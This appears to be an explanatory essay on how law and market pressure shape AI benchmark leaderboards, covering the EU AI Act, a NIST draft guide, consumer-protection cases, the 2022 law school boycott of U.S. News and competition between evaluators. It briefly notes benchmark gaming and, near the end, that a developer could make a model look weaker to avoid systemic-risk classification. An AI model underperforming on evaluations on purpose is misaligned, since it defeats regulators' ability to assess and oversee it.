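No major law specifies how public leaderboards must rank AI models, but several affect how developers test models or what they may say about the results. The table separates duties from advice.

| Source | What it asks for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Evaluation with standardised, up-to-date methods, including attempts to make the model misbehave | Yes, for developers |
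| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Accuracy levels and measures stated in the instructions | Yes, once these provisions apply |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Rigorous evaluation of serious risks | No, but signing offers a way to show compliance |
| NIST draft guide to benchmark evaluation | Good practice in choosing tests, running them and reporting results | No |
| US and EU consumer law | No misleading claims about products | Yes, for sellers |
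| US federal purchasing order | Truthful models that acknowledge uncertainty | Yes, for agencies, and for sellers through contracts |

The European Union's rules come closest to regulating benchmarks. The AI Act requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, but does not specify any or mandate a particular score. Its strictest testing requirements apply to the most capable general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

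The code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers severe risks such as help with biological weapons. That chapter doesn't cover a confident wrong answer about a museum's opening date, so the code does little to directly support everyday honesty.

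In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre warned against relying too heavily on benchmarks after reviewing about 100 studies of their shortcomings. The problems included contaminated data, poor documentation, gaming, and tests that don't measure what their names suggest. The review gives regulators reason to examine a benchmark before writing it into a rule, though it has no legal force.

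The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide in January 2026, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It covers choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it, and reporting the results with their uncertainty. If developers followed it, a lead of a few points would be harder to present as a victory. They can ignore it without penalty unless a customer or another agency requires it.

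Consumer law has more force, and regulators have already applied it to claims about accuracy. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general text. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies over the very low hallucination rates the company had advertised to hospitals. The company agreed to explain what such figures mean and how it calculated them.

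These cases suggest that a leaderboard claim could be grounds for a complaint, particularly if the ranked model differs from the one on sale. The complaint might fail, though. Meta disclosed in its fine print that the Arena version of Maverick was experimental, so a regulator would have to show that buyers were still likely to be misled about something that mattered to them. A true but selective claim, such as first place on one of 20 tests, would be even harder to challenge. Consumer law therefore discourages false advertising much more than it discourages training towards a score.

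Large customers can reward qualities that leaderboards leave out. An order President Trump signed in July 2025 requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete. The order, better known for opposing what it calls "woke AI", doesn't name a benchmark. An agency could enforce the requirement with its own unpublished questions and a penalty for wrong answers. If it accepts a developer's description instead, the contract will affect the developer's documents more than its models. Private buyers can also use their own tests, as Jane Street does for coding.

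### When law schools withdrew

Those being ranked can also pressure an operator by refusing to cooperate. On 16 November 2022, Yale Law School announced that it would stop giving data to *U.S. News*, and Harvard followed the same day. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, argued that the ranking penalised schools for supporting public-service careers and giving need-based aid. By early 2023 about 40 schools had joined them, roughly a fifth of those ranked.

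*U.S. News* kept ranking the law schools. It did not need their help, because the American Bar Association, which accredits them, publishes figures on admissions, jobs and bar exam results. But it cut the weight of opinion surveys from 40% of the score to 25%, and the combined weight of applicants' test scores, grades and acceptance rates from about 21% to 10%. It raised the weight of employment ten months after graduation from 14% to 33%, and that of success in the bar exam from 3% to 25%.

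*U.S. News* also began to give full credit for long-term fellowships, many of them in public service, that schools fund for their own graduates. Yale had complained that the ranking did not do this. The magazine stopped counting spending per student, which schools had reported themselves. It kept ranking the schools that boycotted it, but the boycott pushed it towards figures that outsiders could check. Despite boycotting, Yale still ranked first in the next edition, tied with Stanford.

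AI developers would find it just as hard to leave. A leaderboard operator can buy access to a public model like any other customer, and Arena says it is "unable to pause or terminate" the test of a public model once it begins. A developer can still withhold unreleased versions, stop buying evaluations and leave the ranking out of its announcements. OpenAI took this last step with SWE-bench Verified. Like Yale, OpenAI or Google could do this more easily than a newcomer.

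Pressure from those being ranked won't necessarily make a leaderboard better for users. The law schools objected most to measures that hurt them, and companies will probably do the same. After OpenAI complained about the standard setup for ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize began publishing a second set of results, on which OpenAI's models scored much higher. There were good technical reasons for that change. But a company could also give technical reasons for dropping an honesty penalty, and an operator that depends on that company for money or early access might find it hard to refuse.

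### One leaderboard or many

Competition between leaderboards should weaken the influence of any single scoring rule, as research on business schools suggests. It also lets operators cover different people and tasks. Scale's leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, ranks models by users' region, profession and age, using votes from people in more than 100 countries, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). A model tuned to software developers' tastes might do less well there.

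However, more leaderboards give a company more chances to come first somewhere. Suppose four equally good developers appear on ten boards, and each has a one-in-four chance of leading any board. The chance that a given developer leads at least one is

1 − (3/4)^10 ≈ 94%

Nearly every company could then advertise a first place won by luck. Real leaderboards share voters and tests, so their results are less independent than this, but the calculation shows why a list of wins means little unless the losses are also reported.

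Competition between evaluators is more dangerous when they compete for developers' fees than when they compete for readers. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance article, a 2011 study by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that Moody's and Standard & Poor's invested more in their reputations where they faced less competition from Fitch. If developers can take their money to a more generous evaluator, adding evaluators may lower standards. Several leaderboards funded by readers, universities or a common fund would avoid this problem, but perhaps none would become prominent enough to change what developers do.

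A single official benchmark would solve the problem of prominence. A government could set an error penalty, keep the questions secret and make every developer take the test. But developers would have far more reason to optimise for a score that decided contracts or permission to sell than for an Arena rank, and any flaw in the test would affect every company at once. Coding benchmarks became unreliable after only a year or two, and official rules usually take longer than that to change.

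An official test of ability can also reward low scores. Under the AI Act, the Commission can use benchmark results, among other criteria, to decide that a model carries systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A developer whose model is close to being classified this way would gain by making it look weaker.

Governments could avoid creating a new target by checking the scores that developers already advertise. An official body could pick published claims at random, buy the product as an ordinary customer would, and repeat the test with new questions. Developers would not know which claims it would check, so they would have reason to make all of them accurate. Such checks would catch ranked models that differ from the ones on sale, and scores that depend on memorised questions. They would not give developers a reason to make their models more honest unless honesty was among the qualities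 they advertised.
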